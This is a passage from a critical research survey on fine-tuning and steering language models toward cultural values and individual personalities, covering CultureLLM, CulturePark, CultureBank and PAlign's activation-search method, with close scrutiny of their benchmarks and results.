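These results are from 2024, and newer models have since superseded GPT-3.5 and Llama-2. Zhang and colleagues applied the same method to the newer Llama-3.3-70B and evaluated it on two Arabic and two Bengali tests. The Arabic average fell from 65.1 to 62.8, while the Bengali average rose from 33.0 to 41.5. So the method can still help where a model is weak, but it can also lower scores where the model is already fairly good.

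Li and colleagues tried 0, 100, 500 and 1,000 reworded questions per culture. Performance improved on most tasks up to 500 but declined on all tasks at 1,000, which they attributed to overfitting. They tested only four amounts, so the best number could be anywhere between 100 and 1,000.

The CultureLLM paper also includes one test that was not classification. GPT-4 wrote 65 open-ended questions on the survey's topics, GPT-3.5 and CultureLLM both answered them, and Gemini Pro picked the answer that better suited the culture. The score is CultureLLM's wins minus its losses, divided by 65. CultureLLM came out ahead for eight of the nine cultures, with scores from 0.215 to 0.615. For Turkish culture it scored −0.062, which is four more losses than wins.

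The two kinds of test don't agree well. Korean had the highest score on the open-ended questions but showed no obvious improvement in classification. Chinese and Spanish were among CultureLLM's best cultures in classification, yet they tied with Arabic for the lowest positive score on the open-ended questions. If both tests measured how well a model represents a culture's values, roughly the same cultures should do well on each. The mismatch is some evidence that at least one test doesn't measure this, though it is weak evidence because it comes from only nine cultures and a single AI judge.

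### From hate-speech detection to cultural values

Li and colleagues justify the step from survey answers to moderation by citing attitude-behaviour consistency, the idea in psychology that people tend to act in line with their opinions. On this view, a model that has learned a culture's opinions should also judge offensive remarks as people in that culture would.

*From Surveys to Narratives* (Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues, 2025) objects that people's stated attitudes often don't match their behaviour, so survey answers may be poor training data for tasks that depend on behaviour. Both papers cite the same 1981 chapter, "Direct experience and attitude-behavior consistency", one to support a link between attitudes and behaviour and the other to support a gap. But even a perfect link in people wouldn't show that training on survey answers teaches a model to recognise insults. People form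 their attitudes and their sense of what is insulting over the same lifetime, in the same society. A model trained on 50 answers about jobs, immigrants and elections has no such common source, except for whatever it had already learned about the culture. It would have to infer from those answers which culture is meant and then apply its existing knowledge of that culture to insults, which is possible but needs separate evidence.

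Li and colleagues say that they checked the correlation with the WVS data and that the improvement does not come from the survey seeds. The appendix they cite contains no correlation or other statistic. In it, they suggest in general terms how the survey might be relevant to each task, for example that attitudes to privacy could affect how people feel about spam filters. If anything, this is a reason to think the survey data should matter, the opposite of their conclusion.

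The gains may come simply from training the model to answer the question. Li and colleagues' own examples suggest this. GPT-3.5 often responded with an appeal for respect and kindness, or said that it couldn't judge a sentence without context, while CultureLLM gave a clear opinion. Every training example has a short, definite answer, so the model is shown hundreds of examples of picking an option. On a test that accepts only "HS" or "NOT_HS", this alone could raise the score.

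Adilazuarda and colleagues repeated the experiment with newer models and found support for this explanation. Before training, 20.1% of answers from the base version of Llama-3.1-8B were invalid, meaning they were nonsensical or didn't address the question. Training on the survey data cut this to 14.7%, and average F1 rose from 23.8 to 27.2. For the version Meta had already trained to follow instructions, invalid answers fell from 21.2% to 10.8%, but F1 also fell, from 30.0 to 28.0. Its judgements had probably deteriorated, since it scored lower despite giving more valid answers.

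They also tested each culture's adapter on every other culture's texts. If the survey answers had taught the models something specific to each culture, the Korean adapter, for example, should do best on the Korean tests. They saw no such pattern for the Llama models.

The test sets make it hard to see cultural differences. Showing that a model can switch perspective requires items whose correct answer depends on the culture. Zhang and colleagues mention the "OK" hand sign, which is fine in the United States and rude in Turkey. In the CultureLLM tests, each culture has its own texts with one set of labels, so a model that applied the same standard of hate speech everywhere and handled nine languages well could do well on all of them. Some of the texts don't come from the culture being tested. For example, CADD, one of the six "Korean" test sets, consists of English posts from Reddit.

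The labels are also less reliable than a score suggests. Two of the German test sets contain the same 469 texts, but a different expert labelled each set. Li and colleagues say the collection's creators wanted to test whether hate speech can be labelled reliably, and that the results indicated low reliability. Some of the difference between models' scores on such a set may reflect how closely their answers match one expert's labels.

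The results support the narrower claim that fine-tuning on this data made GPT-3.5 better at moderation in several languages. One could test whether the values caused the gain by training a model on another country's answers, or on the right country's answers in shuffled order, and seeing whether the gain disappears. The cross-testing by Adilazuarda and colleagues comes closest to this, and its results don't favour the cultural explanation.

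### CulturePark: training data from role-played conversations

Cheng Li was also the lead author of *CulturePark* (Li, Teney and colleagues, 2024), a method meant to get more out of each survey answer. Copies of GPT-3.5 play people from different cultures and discuss the survey questions. An English-speaking character called Lily talks to a delegate from another culture, such as Abdul, who is Arab, or Javier, who is Spanish-speaking. On the question about parents, Abdul might explain that he equates his parents' happiness with his own success, and Lily might reply that she tries to balance her family's expectations with her own happiness.

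The prompt gives each character the survey answers from its culture and instructs it to stick to them. Without this instruction, Abdul's opinions contradicted those of real Arab respondents. Further prompts keep the conversation from repeating itself, for example by asking whether anything else in the speaker's culture relates to the topic.

The conversations started from about 4,100 questions and answers from the WVS and the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys. Li and colleagues then filtered the results in three steps:

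- GPT-4 extracts the opinions that the delegate expresses about his or her own culture.
- GPT-4 compares each opinion with the original survey answer. It drops irrelevant opinions and rewrites contradictory ones, which stay only if they pass a second check.
- A clustering algorithm groups similar opinions, up to ten groups at a time, and the program keeps one from each group at random.

This left about 41,000 training examples for eight cultures, the same cultures as CultureLLM's except English. GPT-4 classed about 60% of the material as beliefs, 30% as norms and 11% as customs. The conversations add content that paraphrases can't, such as an explanation of *sabr*, an Arabic term for patience and resilience. But that content reflects how GPT-3.5 portrays an Arab speaker, and the filter checks only whether an opinion fits the survey answer, so a stereotype that fits will pass.

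Li and colleagues fine-tuned one GPT-3.5 model per culture and tested them on 41 moderation datasets with 48,895 texts, many of them from the CultureLLM tests. The models beat GPT-4 for five of the eight cultures and came close for the other three. This is again a 2024 result against models that are no longer current. For four of the cultures, they also report average F1 after each stage of filtering:

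| Training data | Arabic | Bengali | Chinese | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (GPT-3.5) | 0.370 | 0.542 | 0.448 | 0.593 |
| Extracted opinions | 0.451 | 0.622 | 0.636 | 0.594 |
| After checking against the survey | 0.486 | 0.635 | 0.678 | 0.604 |
| After removing near-duplicates | 0.514 | 0.644 | 0.692 | 0.603 |

Most of the improvement was there before any checking, except in Portuguese, where nothing made much difference. The large gain in Chinese is an average over only two tasks, detecting bias and detecting spam. CultureLLM's Chinese model scored 0.487 on bias and 0.606 on spam, and CulturePark's scored 0.530 and 0.854. Most of CulturePark's advantage is in detecting spam, which has little to do with Chinese values. Zhang and colleagues, who built a system that guesses which culture a text belongs to, found that it did relatively badly on spam and suggested that spam is less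 tied to culture.

The conversations themselves seem to help. In a comparison on Chinese, Korean and Turkish tests, Li and colleagues had GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 list ten reasons for each survey answer and trained on those lists instead of the conversations. GPT-4's lists gave better results than GPT-3.5's, but the role-played conversations gave better results than either, even though GPT-3.5 had written them.

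Two other tests measure values more directly. In the first, the models answered the 24 questions of Hofstede's 2013 Values Survey Module, and Li and colleagues compared their scores on his six dimensions with the published ones. The CulturePark models came much closer to the published scores than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did. However, the system prompt that Li and colleagues quote describes a chatbot that "knows culture very well" but doesn't name a culture. If nothing else told GPT-4 which culture to represent, the test compared the Korean model's answers, for example, with GPT-4's default ones, and naming the culture in the prompt might have closed much of the gap.

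In the second test, 24 people learned about a culture by talking to either GPT-4 or a CulturePark model, and then took the Hofstede questionnaire as an exam. Those who talked to CulturePark gave answers closer to the published scores (an average distance of 176, against 216 for GPT-4) and were more satisfied (4.33 out of 5, against 3). CulturePark did better for all six cultures, but only two people per culture used each model. Many participants complained that GPT-4 was vague and wouldn't take a position, even when told to act as someone from the culture. They may have preferred CulturePark partly because it was more direct, which could also explain the moderation scores.

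### One joint model or several

Li and colleagues conclude from the CultureLLM results that a single model may not be the best solution, because data from different cultures can interfere with each other. The clearest case is Korean, where the average score was 0.642 for untrained GPT-3.5 and 0.571 for the joint model, while the culture-specific model stayed close to GPT-3.5's score. They cited the same concern in *CulturePark*, where they trained only separate models. Xu and colleagues concluded the opposite from CultureSPA, whose joint model did slightly better than the separate ones.

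Later work has repeated the comparison. The table gives cultural alignment scores for Xu and colleagues and average F1 (in percent) for the rest, so scores are comparable only between the last two columns of the same row.

| Study | Base model | Training examples per culture | Culture-specific | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues (CultureLLM) | GPT-3.5 | about 550 | about 63.7 | 59.7 |
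| Li and colleagues (CultureLLM) | Llama-2-70B | about 550 | 40.9 | 40.0 |
| Xu and colleagues, 20% of data | Llama-3-8B | about 690 | 66.2 | 65.5 |
| Xu and colleagues, all data | Llama-3-8B | about 3,450 | 66.8 | 67.3 |
| Zhang and colleagues, survey only | Llama-3.1-8B | about 50 | 43.5 | 39.9 |
| Zhang and colleagues, with paraphrases | Llama-3.1-8B | about 1,000 | 47.9 | 50.2 |

Whether separate or joint models do better seems to depend on the amount of data. Separate models do better in the rows with fewer than 700 examples per culture, and joint models do better in the rows with 1,000 or more. The two rows from Zhang and colleagues are the most informative, because they use the same base model, cultures and tests and differ only in the data. Paraphrases add no facts about a culture, so their benefit to the joint model must come from repetition. A plausible reason is that a joint model,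 unlike a separate one, has to learn which opening line goes with which set of answers, and needs many repetitions to do so.

Zhang and colleagues found an exception when they also trained Qwen-2.5-7B and tested it for five countries on CulturalBench, a set of questions about cultural knowledge. Even with the survey answers alone, the joint model averaged higher than the separate models, at 49.8 against 47.2. The lead came entirely from Spain, and the joint model was slightly behind over the other four countries.

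The kind of data may matter too. CultureLLM's targets are real survey answers, which differ between cultures for the same question and can contradict what the base model would have said. CultureSPA's targets are the base model's own answers, so its joint model can already match answers to prompts before training and is less likely to mix up the cultures.

The tests also measure different skills. CultureSPA's survey test has the model answer the same questions as a Kenyan and as a German, so the score depends on telling cultures apart, which is where joint training should help most. The moderation tests reward general skill at classification, and they are mostly in the target language, which already reveals the culture. The base model is a less likely explanation, since separate models did better on both GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-70B, which are quite different systems.

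Chance could explain some of the disagreement. Zhang and colleagues trained each model five times, and the joint model's scores on Arabic hate speech had a standard deviation of 14 points. Even with paraphrases, the joint model led for only three of their five cultures. They still interpret their results as evidence of interference, because adding cultures did not always help. Given that much variation, the one-point difference on Llama-2-70B and the half-point difference in CultureSPA are too small to mean much. A culture prompt without any training averaged 48.7 on the same ten tests, slightly above the separate models with paraphrases.

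More recent work does find a modest disadvantage to sharing an adapter across languages. *CoCoA* (2026) compares ten adapters, one for each language setting, with a single adapter trained on all ten datasets. On its main measure of cultural bias, where lower is better, the shared adapter lowered the score from 36.4 to 17.2, about 91% of the improvement from the separate ones. On a second measure, where 50 is balanced, the separate adapters reached 50.3 and the shared one overshot to 56.2. Part of the overshoot came from a training setting that didn't suit every language, and the rest is consistent with interference.

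*CuMA* (2026) describes the problem as mean collapse, in which a model trained on conflicting values spreads its answers across the options instead of settling on one. It uses a compromise between the two designs, a single model with many small adapters, only a few of which are active for a given demographic profile. This lowered the entropy of the model's answers, a measure of how spread out they are, from about 1.38 to 1.17. Lower entropy is an improvement only if the people who fit the profile largely agree, since a spread of answers may represent a divided group more faithfully.

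## Testing on practical questions about customs: CultureBank

People who ask a chatbot about another culture often want practical advice, such as whether to tip in a Japanese restaurant. Survey questions and hate-speech labels don't test whether a model can give such advice. *CultureBank* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2024) collected online accounts of customs, trained models on them, and tested the models on questions that a traveller or a new employee might ask.

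### From TikTok comments to 11,754 entries

The raw material was 34,000 TikTok posts with the hashtags #culturaldifference and #cultureshock, dating from May 2019 to August 2023, and 720,000 comments in English. Shi and colleagues processed the comments in six steps:

1. A small classifier, trained on 280 labelled examples, picks out the comments about culture.
2. Llama-2-70B turns each comment into a record with fields such as the cultural group, the setting, who does what to whom, and why. It also marks the record 1 if the comment treats the behaviour as normal and 0 if not.
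3. A clustering algorithm groups similar records about the same cultural group. Clusters with fewer than five records are dropped.
4. Mixtral-8x7B, an open model that Shi and colleagues fine-tuned on 1,000 summaries by GPT-4, condenses each cluster into one entry. If the comments conflict, its instructions are to keep only the dominant opinion.
5. The average of the 1s and 0s becomes the entry's agreement level, rounded to one decimal place.
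6. Software flags toxic or controversial entries, people review many of them, and another tool removes personal information.

| Stage | Left afterwards | Measured quality |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance filter | 400,000 comments | 79% correct on 100 comments |
| Extraction into fields | 400,000 comments | 82% correct on 240 examples |
| Clustering | 13,000 clusters | silhouette score of 0.14 |
| Summarising | 13,000 entries | 89.7% for fidelity, 96.6% for coherence |
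| Moderation | 11,754 entries | classifier 77% correct on 117 examples |

Clustering looks like the weakest stage. Its silhouette score is 0.14, on a scale where values close to 1 mean the clusters are well separated and values close to 0 mean they overlap. Comments about one custom may therefore be scattered over several entries, and one entry may mix several customs.

Four annotators checked 200 finished entries and found 98.5% well formatted, 93.3% traceable and 84.5% meaningful, so about one in six gave no real insight into a culture. "Traceable" means only that related information exists online. Shi and colleagues didn't check whether the entries were true, because self-reported customs are hard to verify.

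The entries cover 730 cultural groups, including Californians, Italian Americans and international students, which national surveys don't usually treat as separate cultures. One entry, with an agreement level of 0.8, describes Norwegians who eat sweets only on Saturdays. Shi and colleagues later used a similar process, with a new filter and extractor, to get another 11,236 entries from 528,000 Reddit comments.

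### An entry about tipping in Japan

Many comments say that people in Japan don't tip. Clustering can put these in a different group from comments that say they do, which would hide the disagreement. An optional step before clustering therefore rewrites negative statements as positive ones and flips their marks. For example, "Japanese do not give tips", marked 1, becomes "Japanese give tips", marked 0.

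This seems to have garbled the resulting entry, which describes attempts to tip as customary in Japan, even though tipping is considered rude or unnecessary there, and calls the practice highly controversial. The phrase "highly controversial" probably comes from GPT-3.5, which turned each entry into a short paragraph. Its instructions suggested describing low agreement that way. But an agreement level near 0 means that nearly all the commenters agree that people don't tip, while a controversy would give a level closer to 0.5. GPT-3.5 used the same instructions for the training texts, so other entries with low agreement may have the same fault.

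Another fine-tuned Mixtral model then writes a scenario, a persona and a question for the entry. Here the scenario is travel advice, and the persona is a generous American planning a first trip to Japan. The traveller asks how to handle tipping without causing misunderstandings, and which words or gestures the locals appreciate. Questions are supposed to touch on the custom without naming it, and GPT-4 scores drafts for relevance and subtlety so that weak ones can be revised. This question names tipping, so it is easier than intended. In a human check, 86% of the questions were grounded in their entries.

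The model being tested is given only the question. GPT-4 then judges whether the model's answer entails the CultureBank entry. The entailment score is the probability that GPT-4 assigns to "yes", as a percentage. Some correct answers probably lose points. For example, telling the traveller to say thank you and leave no tip is good advice, but it doesn't support the claim that attempts to tip are customary.

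### Training on the entries

Shi and colleagues split the TikTok entries into 9,402 for training, 1,183 for validation and 1,169 for testing. They first wrote out the training entries as paragraphs and used SFT on them. They then took 2,000 practical questions on which the base model had scored below 60, and generated better answers by putting the relevant entry in the prompt. A second round of training, with either SFT or DPO, taught the model to give such answers without seeing the entry.

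The table shows entailment scores on the test entries, split by how many comments support each one.

| Model | All 1,169 | Over 50 comments (70 entries) | 20 to 50 (175) | 20 or fewer (924) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 62.5 | 71.2 | 66.0 | 61.2 |
| Llama-2-7B, SFT twice | 64.7 | 75.7 | 67.1 | 63.8 |
| GPT-4 | 66.1 | 75.8 | 67.9 | 65.0 |
| Mixtral | 66.9 | 73.9 | 67.4 | 66.3 |
| Mixtral, SFT twice | 67.5 | 73.3 | 70.3 | 66.6 |
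| Mixtral, SFT then DPO | 68.7 | 72.4 | 70.5 | 68.1 |

The best version of Mixtral gained 1.8 points, about 40% of the 4.4-point gap between the best and worst of the six untrained models that Shi and colleagues tested. Mixtral improved on customs with fewer comments and got slightly worse on the most discussed ones, perhaps because its earlier training had already covered those. That group has only 70 entries, so the drop could also be noise.

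Two people also compared answers from pairs of models, without knowing which model wrote which, on 50 questions per pair. The DPO model's answer was more culturally aware than the base model's 36% of the time, equally good 49% of the time, and worse about 15% of the time. That is about 18 wins to 7 or 8 losses, a fairly clear lead for such a small sample. Against GPT-4, the SFT model won 46% of the comparisons and tied 38%.

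The raters agreed closely with each other, but Shi and colleagues admit that it was hard to decide which answer was more culturally aware, partly because the raters weren't from the cultures they were judging. The trained models gave shorter answers with more local detail, while GPT-4 tended to give generic lists. For example, when a traveller asked how to enjoy European dairy products safely, GPT-4 gave ten general tips, such as watching portion sizes. The trained model recommended artisanal cheese shops in France and Parmigiano Reggiano in Italy, but also Prosciutto di Parma, which is a ham, not a dairy product. Raters who don't know a culture may reward specific details that they can't check.

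Shi and colleagues also tested the models on two tasks they hadn't been trained on. On GlobalOpinionQA, which compares a model's spread of answers with survey results from each country, Mixtral's similarity score rose from 79.5 to 81.8 after SFT and to 80.5 after DPO. CultureNLI asks whether one sentence follows from another, with separate labels from Americans and Indians. The SFT model's F1 rose from 59.9 to 61.5 on the American labels and from 60.8 to 61.3 on the Indian ones. The F1 of the DPO model, which did best on practical questions, fell to 56.3 and 55.4, although Shi and colleagues conclude that their fine-tuned models beat the originals on both tasks.

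### Knowing a custom and expressing a value

The tipping question tests knowledge of what people in a culture do and expect. It doesn't test cultural values, which are views about what is good or important, such as the view that service is a duty that needs no reward. A model can correctly answer that Japanese diners don't tip and still describe tipping as the decent thing to do.

The entailment test doesn't require the model to adopt anyone's values. The traveller is American, and the prompt describes the model as a helpful assistant without giving it a culture. A model with thoroughly American values could get full marks, so the test provides little evidence about steerability.

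Another CultureBank entry describes how parents in Iceland leave babies outside to nap in the cold, and many believe that the air helps them sleep. The practical question comes from a newcomer to Reykjavik who is worried about colleagues' children at an outdoor event, and a good answer explains the custom. The same custom could be used to test values by telling the model to answer as an Icelandic parent and asking whether leaving a baby outside in the cold is irresponsible.

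*Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* uses a similar distinction to filter questions, including 22,990 from CultureBank. It keeps a question only if values have to determine the answer. It discards questions that facts or rules can settle, and those where the person has already chosen a goal and only needs help achieving it. The tipping question would presumably fail, because the American traveller has already decided to show gratitude without causing offence and needs only the local etiquette.

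Behaviour is also a poor guide to the values behind it. In the same study, a participant from Singapore and one from China both wanted media companies held responsible for spreading misinformation, but the Singaporean stressed accuracy while the Chinese participant stressed social order. A database entry that recorded only their shared position would leave out this difference.

The human comparisons and the entailment scores both measure how well a model uses cultural knowledge in advice. CultureNLI mostly measures knowledge too, since the model has to predict what an American or an Indian would infer. GlobalOpinionQA comes closest to measuring values, because the model has to answer opinion questions from a named country's perspective. The gains there are small, but they are some evidence that learning about customs also affects the opinions a model expresses.

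Knowing a custom and applying it are also different skills, and models often failed to apply a custom they knew when a user needed advice. Shi and colleagues asked models directly whether most people in a group would agree with a described behaviour. GPT-3.5 did better than GPT-4 on this yes-or-no test (macro F1 of 65.4 against 58.9) but worse on the practical questions. Later work has begun to score these abilities separately. For instance, *The Role of Dataset Linguistic Structure in the Cultural Awareness* (2026) reports knowledge, values and norms as three dimensions for models fine-tuned in Arabic, Japanese and Chinese.

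### Who posts about culture shock

Shi and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to post about customs that surprise them, so the data overstate striking differences and leave out ordinary life. The extraction step's instructions add to this bias by excluding behaviour that many cultures share. CultureSPA's selection rule has a similar effect because it drops answers that stay the same when the prompt names a culture.

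Many of the commenters are probably travellers or migrants describing someone else's culture. One entry is about Americans in France confused by electricity bills and driving habits. The extraction instructions include no check on whether a commenter belongs to the group described. Using only English comments narrows the sample further. A Japanese person who comments in English under #cultureshock probably has more contact with foreigners than most people in Japan.

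The topics also differ by platform. Etiquette and food are the two largest named topics on TikTok, while cultural exchange and community identity together make up almost 39% of the Reddit entries. Religious practices account for less than 1% of entries on either platform, so CultureBank is a poor source for learning religious values.

Many earlier databases present customs as if everyone followed them. The agreement level corrects this by showing where accounts differ. For example, the entry that Australians don't usually tip has an agreement level of 0.5. But the level is based only on people who commented, and averaging their comments doesn't make them a representative sample of Australians.

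The agreement level is also imprecise for small clusters. If 80% of all potential commenters considered a behaviour normal, five random comments would all call it normal about a third of the time ($0.8^5 \approx 0.33$), giving an agreement level of 1.0. In the test set, 79% of entries are based on 20 comments or fewer. Comments under the same video may also echo each other, which would make unanimity more common.

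Even insiders' comments mostly describe what they think their community does, which can differ from what they personally value. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* collected both kinds of judgement from more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, and found the two similar but not the same. It cautions that people's perceptions of their community may favour highly visible norms, repeat stereotypes and lag behind changes in personal priorities.

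### Later results with CultureBank

Yao and colleagues, whose comparison of datasets included CultureSPA's, also trained a joint model on 18,396 CultureBank entries and used prompts to apply it to each culture. The baseline was again the untrained model with a role-play prompt. They tested knowledge with CulturalBench, which has 1,227 four-option questions. The hard version turns each question into four true-or-false statements, and the model must judge all four correctly. Each cell gives the baseline's score first and the CultureBank model's second.

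| Base model | Knowledge, easy | Knowledge, hard | Pew opinion questions | WVS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.8 / 68.0 | 38.6 / 12.4 | 54.1 / 57.1 | 63.9 / 57.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.4 / 72.3 | 36.7 / 27.3 | 55.8 / 56.4 | 65.0 / 62.5 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 81.3 / 81.8 | 48.3 / 41.9 | 54.8 / 55.9 | 67.2 / 67.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3 / 90.8 | 63.5 / 60.0 | 53.8 / 56.8 | 69.9 / 68.1 |

After training on CultureBank, all four models scored lower on the hard knowledge test, although one would expect a database of customs to help most with knowledge. Llama's score dropped to 12.4, where random guessing would give about 6. Scores on the easy test barely changed, so the models probably hadn't forgotten the facts. Nearly every CultureBank text asserts that some custom exists, which may have made the models too ready to accept any statement about a culture. Counting how often the trained models wrongly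 answered "true" would test this explanation.

On questions about opinions, all four trained models beat the role-play prompt on Pew, by between 0.6 and 3 points, but did worse on the WVS. Averaged over all the benchmarks, including open-ended conversation, the prompt alone did better for all four models, though by only 0.3 points for GPT-4.1.

CultureBank has also been used to train newer models. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes giving Qwen3-235B a user question, a persona and relevant CultureBank entries, and having it write answers in British English as training data. This resembles Shi and colleagues' second stage, because the new model learns from answers written with access to the entries. The report says that members of the cultural groups concerned validated CultureBank, but the annotators' check for format, traceability and meaningfulness doesn't support so strong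 a claim.

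## Testing against a person's other answers: PAlign and value injection

CultureBank's entries and the majority answers in the World Values Survey both describe groups. A cleaner test is to give the model some of one person's answers to a questionnaire and have it predict the rest. Zhu, Weng and colleagues (2025) ran this test with personality questionnaires in *Personality Alignment of Large Language Models*. Their project, PAlign, consists of a dataset called PAPI and a method called Personality Activation Search (PAS).

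The questionnaires measure the Big Five, the five broad traits that many psychologists use to describe personality: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency towards anxiety, anger and low mood). People rate statements such as "Worry about things" or "Love large parties" on a five-point scale from "very accurate" to "very inaccurate".

Most of these statements describe how a person behaves and feels, not what the person thinks is good. Someone who gets angry easily may well disapprove of their own temper. Zhu and colleagues often use "values" and "personality" interchangeably, but their results are evidence about whether a model can be made to answer like a particular person, and only indirectly about that person's values.

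### 120 answers in, 300 answers out

PAPI contains answers to Big Five personality tests from 307,313 volunteers, who took them online between 1998 and 2019. About 60% were women, and the average age was 25. The model gets a person's answers to a 120-item questionnaire (IPIP-NEO-120) and has to predict their answers to a 300-item one (IPIP-NEO-300).

The two questionnaires are not independent, because Johnson (2014) made the short form from the long one (*Measuring thirty facets of the Five Factor Model*). The long form divides each of the five traits into six narrower facets, with ten items per facet, and Johnson kept four items from each facet. The short form's 120 items are therefore all in the long form and make up 40% of it.

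The answers are probably the same too. Kajonius and Johnson (2019), in *Supplementary materials to "Assessing the structure of the Five Factor Model"*, archived a file with 307,313 people's answers to the 300-item form, exactly the number of people in PAPI. Apparently each person filled in the long form once, and the "120-item answers" are a subset of those answers.

If the test includes the shared items, a model gets credit for repeating what it was given. Zhu and colleagues excluded these items from a later test in which the model writes free text, but their definition of the main score does not specify whether they also excluded them from that score.

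Even the other 180 items are not very new. Johnson removed some items from the short form because they nearly duplicated others. For example, he kept "Dislike changes" and replaced "Don't like the idea of change" with "Prefer variety to routine". The long form still includes the duplicate, so a model given someone's answer to "Dislike changes" can easily predict their answer to it. The test shows that a model can extend a person's answers to closely related statements, which is a weaker kind of generalisation than predicting, say, political opinions from personality.

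PAPI also has a smaller part on the "Dark Triad" of Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy, with 18,192 other people's answers to 27 statements. The model gets 18 of each person's answers and predicts the other nine, so here the training and test items don't overlap.

### The score, and what guessing would get

Options count from 5 for "very accurate" down to 1 for "very inaccurate". If $m_{ik}$ is the model's answer to item $k$ when it imitates person $i$, and $p_{ik}$ is the person's own answer, the score for a trait $d$ is

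$$\text{Score}_d = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\frac{1}{N_{d,i}}\sum_{k}\left|m_{ik}-p_{ik}\right|$$

where $M$ is the number of people and $N_{d,i}$ the number of items on that trait. Zero is a perfect match and 4 is the worst possible score.

Suppose a woman answers three statements about extraversion with 5, 4 and 2, and the model answers 4, 4 and 4. The differences are 1, 0 and 2, so her score is $3/3 = 1.0$, which means the model is one option away from her answers on average. Unlike the cultural alignment score in the CultureSPA experiments, this measure doesn't square the differences, so one miss by two options counts the same as two misses by one option each.

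Without any information about a person, a model can answer at random or always choose the middle option. If the person's answers are spread evenly over the five options, random answers miss by 1.6 on average and the middle option misses by 1.2. The middle option misses by less for people who avoid the extremes. A useful method should therefore score well below 1.2.

By these figures, a program that copied the 120 known answers and chose the middle option for the other 180 items would score $0.6 \times 1.2 = 0.72$ over all 300, without any model of personality. PAS's best score on any trait is also 0.72. This is a coincidence, since PAS has no obvious way to copy single answers, but the absolute scores are hard to interpret without knowing which items they include.

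A perfect score of zero is also unrealistic, because people who take the same questionnaire twice don't give identical answers. The difference between their two sets of answers would be a better standard of success.

### Personality Activation Search

PAS changes the model's internal processing as it produces an answer. A language model processes text in layers, each containing attention heads, small components that gather information from other parts of the text. Each head outputs a short list of numbers, called its activations. PAS finds the heads whose activations best separate agreement from disagreement with personality statements, then adds a fixed shift to their output.

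1. The program turns questionnaire statements into short texts that ask "Do you agree?" and end in "Yes" (the positive examples) or "No" (the negative ones). It runs them through the model and records every head's activations. The paper doesn't spell out how the person's own answers determine the examples. Presumably a "Yes" counts as positive only for statements that the person agreed with, since otherwise the procedure would find the same direction for everyone.
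2. For each head, it trains a probe, a simple classifier that tries to tell positive from negative examples. The probe computes

$$p_\theta(x) = \text{sigmoid}(\langle\theta, x\rangle)$$

where $x$ is the list of activations and $\theta$ a list of weights of the same length. It learns $\theta$ from 60% of the examples.

3. The other 40% show how accurate each probe is. The program keeps the $K$ heads with the most accurate probes and leaves the rest of the model alone.
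4. For each of these heads, the direction of $\theta$ is the direction in which the two kinds of example differ most clearly. PAS adds a vector $\sigma$ along this direction to the head's output, multiplied by a strength $\alpha$. With $\text{Att}$ for what the head normally computes and $Q$ for the matrix that feeds its output back into the model, a layer then works as follows:

$$x_{l+1} = x_l + \sum_{h} Q_l^h\left(\text{Att}_l^h(P_l^h x_l) + \alpha\,\sigma_l^h\right)$$

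5. A search tries values of $\alpha$ between 0 and 10, and narrows the range step by step until it finds the one with the lowest score. This works if the score falls to a single minimum and then rises again.

With Llama-3-8B, the number of heads matters little between 6 and 24. Zhu and colleagues report an average score over the Big Five of 0.91 with 6 heads, 0.89 with 12 and 0.88 with 24, but 0.96 with 48. They infer that relatively few heads carry information about personality; 24 is about 2% of the model's 1,024 heads.

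An example in the paper's appendix shows the effect of changing the strength, $\alpha$. A nervous user who is conscientious and introverted asks how to prepare for a job interview. The unmodified model ($\alpha = 0$) gives a few lines of standard advice, including to practise with a friend. At $\alpha = 1$, it suggests practising "alone or with a close friend". At 4, the value found by the search, it gives a nine-step plan. At 7, the plan has twelve steps and includes a spreadsheet of likely questions, a trial run of the journey and a reminder to bring two pens.

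### Where the person's traits are stored

PAS leaves the language model's weights unchanged. It learns only a set of shifts for each person, which Zhu and colleagues put at about 1,000 numbers, roughly a ten-millionth of the model's size. The true number may be nearer 3,000, because each head in Llama-3-8B outputs 128 numbers, so 24 heads need 3,072. Zhu and colleagues call the approach "training-free", although Shetty and colleagues class it as training-based.

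Both labels are partly right, because PAS trains the probes but not the language model. It is therefore poor evidence for claims that a method "encodes" values in a model's parameters. PAS works only if the model already represents the difference between people who would agree with a statement and people who wouldn't, which it then finds and exaggerates. Setting $\alpha$ to zero restores the original model exactly.

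PAS works like a very small adapter, even though it doesn't change the model's parameters. Its formula adds $\alpha Q\sigma$ at each chosen head, and this term doesn't depend on the user's question, so an engineer could store it permanently in the model as a bias, an ordinary kind of parameter, and get the same output. A LoRA adapter multiplies its input by a matrix, so its effect depends directly on the text, while PAS adds the same term whatever the topic. Later layers can respond to that term differently in different contexts, but PAS has limited ability to represent someone who is orderly at work and careless at home.

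Because the shifts take up only a few kilobytes per person, one deployed copy of the model can serve millions of people. By the definitions used for cultural training, this is a hybrid of the joint and culture-specific designs, since everyone shares the model but each person's shifts still have to be loaded. The method requires access to the model's internals, which users of a commercial chatbot don't have.

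### Comparison with prompting and training

Zhu and colleagues tested 300 people on each questionnaire. The table shows the scores averaged over the Big Five traits and the Dark Triad traits. Lower scores are better.

| Method | Big Five: Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B | GPT-4o | Dark Triad: Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known answers in the prompt | 1.19 | 1.04 | 0.88 | 1.73 | 1.58 | 0.80 |
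| Description of the person in the prompt | 1.41 | 1.42 | 1.54 | 1.74 | 1.69 | 1.74 |
| PPO | 1.52 | 1.51 | – | 1.88 | 1.79 | – |
| DPO | 1.49 | 1.44 | – | 1.84 | 1.70 | – |
| Personalized-Soups | 1.00 | 1.04 | – | 1.56 | 1.61 | – |
| PAS | 0.88 | 0.95 | – | 1.49 | 1.49 | – |

PPO, or proximal policy optimisation, is a form of reinforcement learning. Personalized-Soups trains separate models for high and low levels of each trait, then mixes them in proportion to the person's scores.

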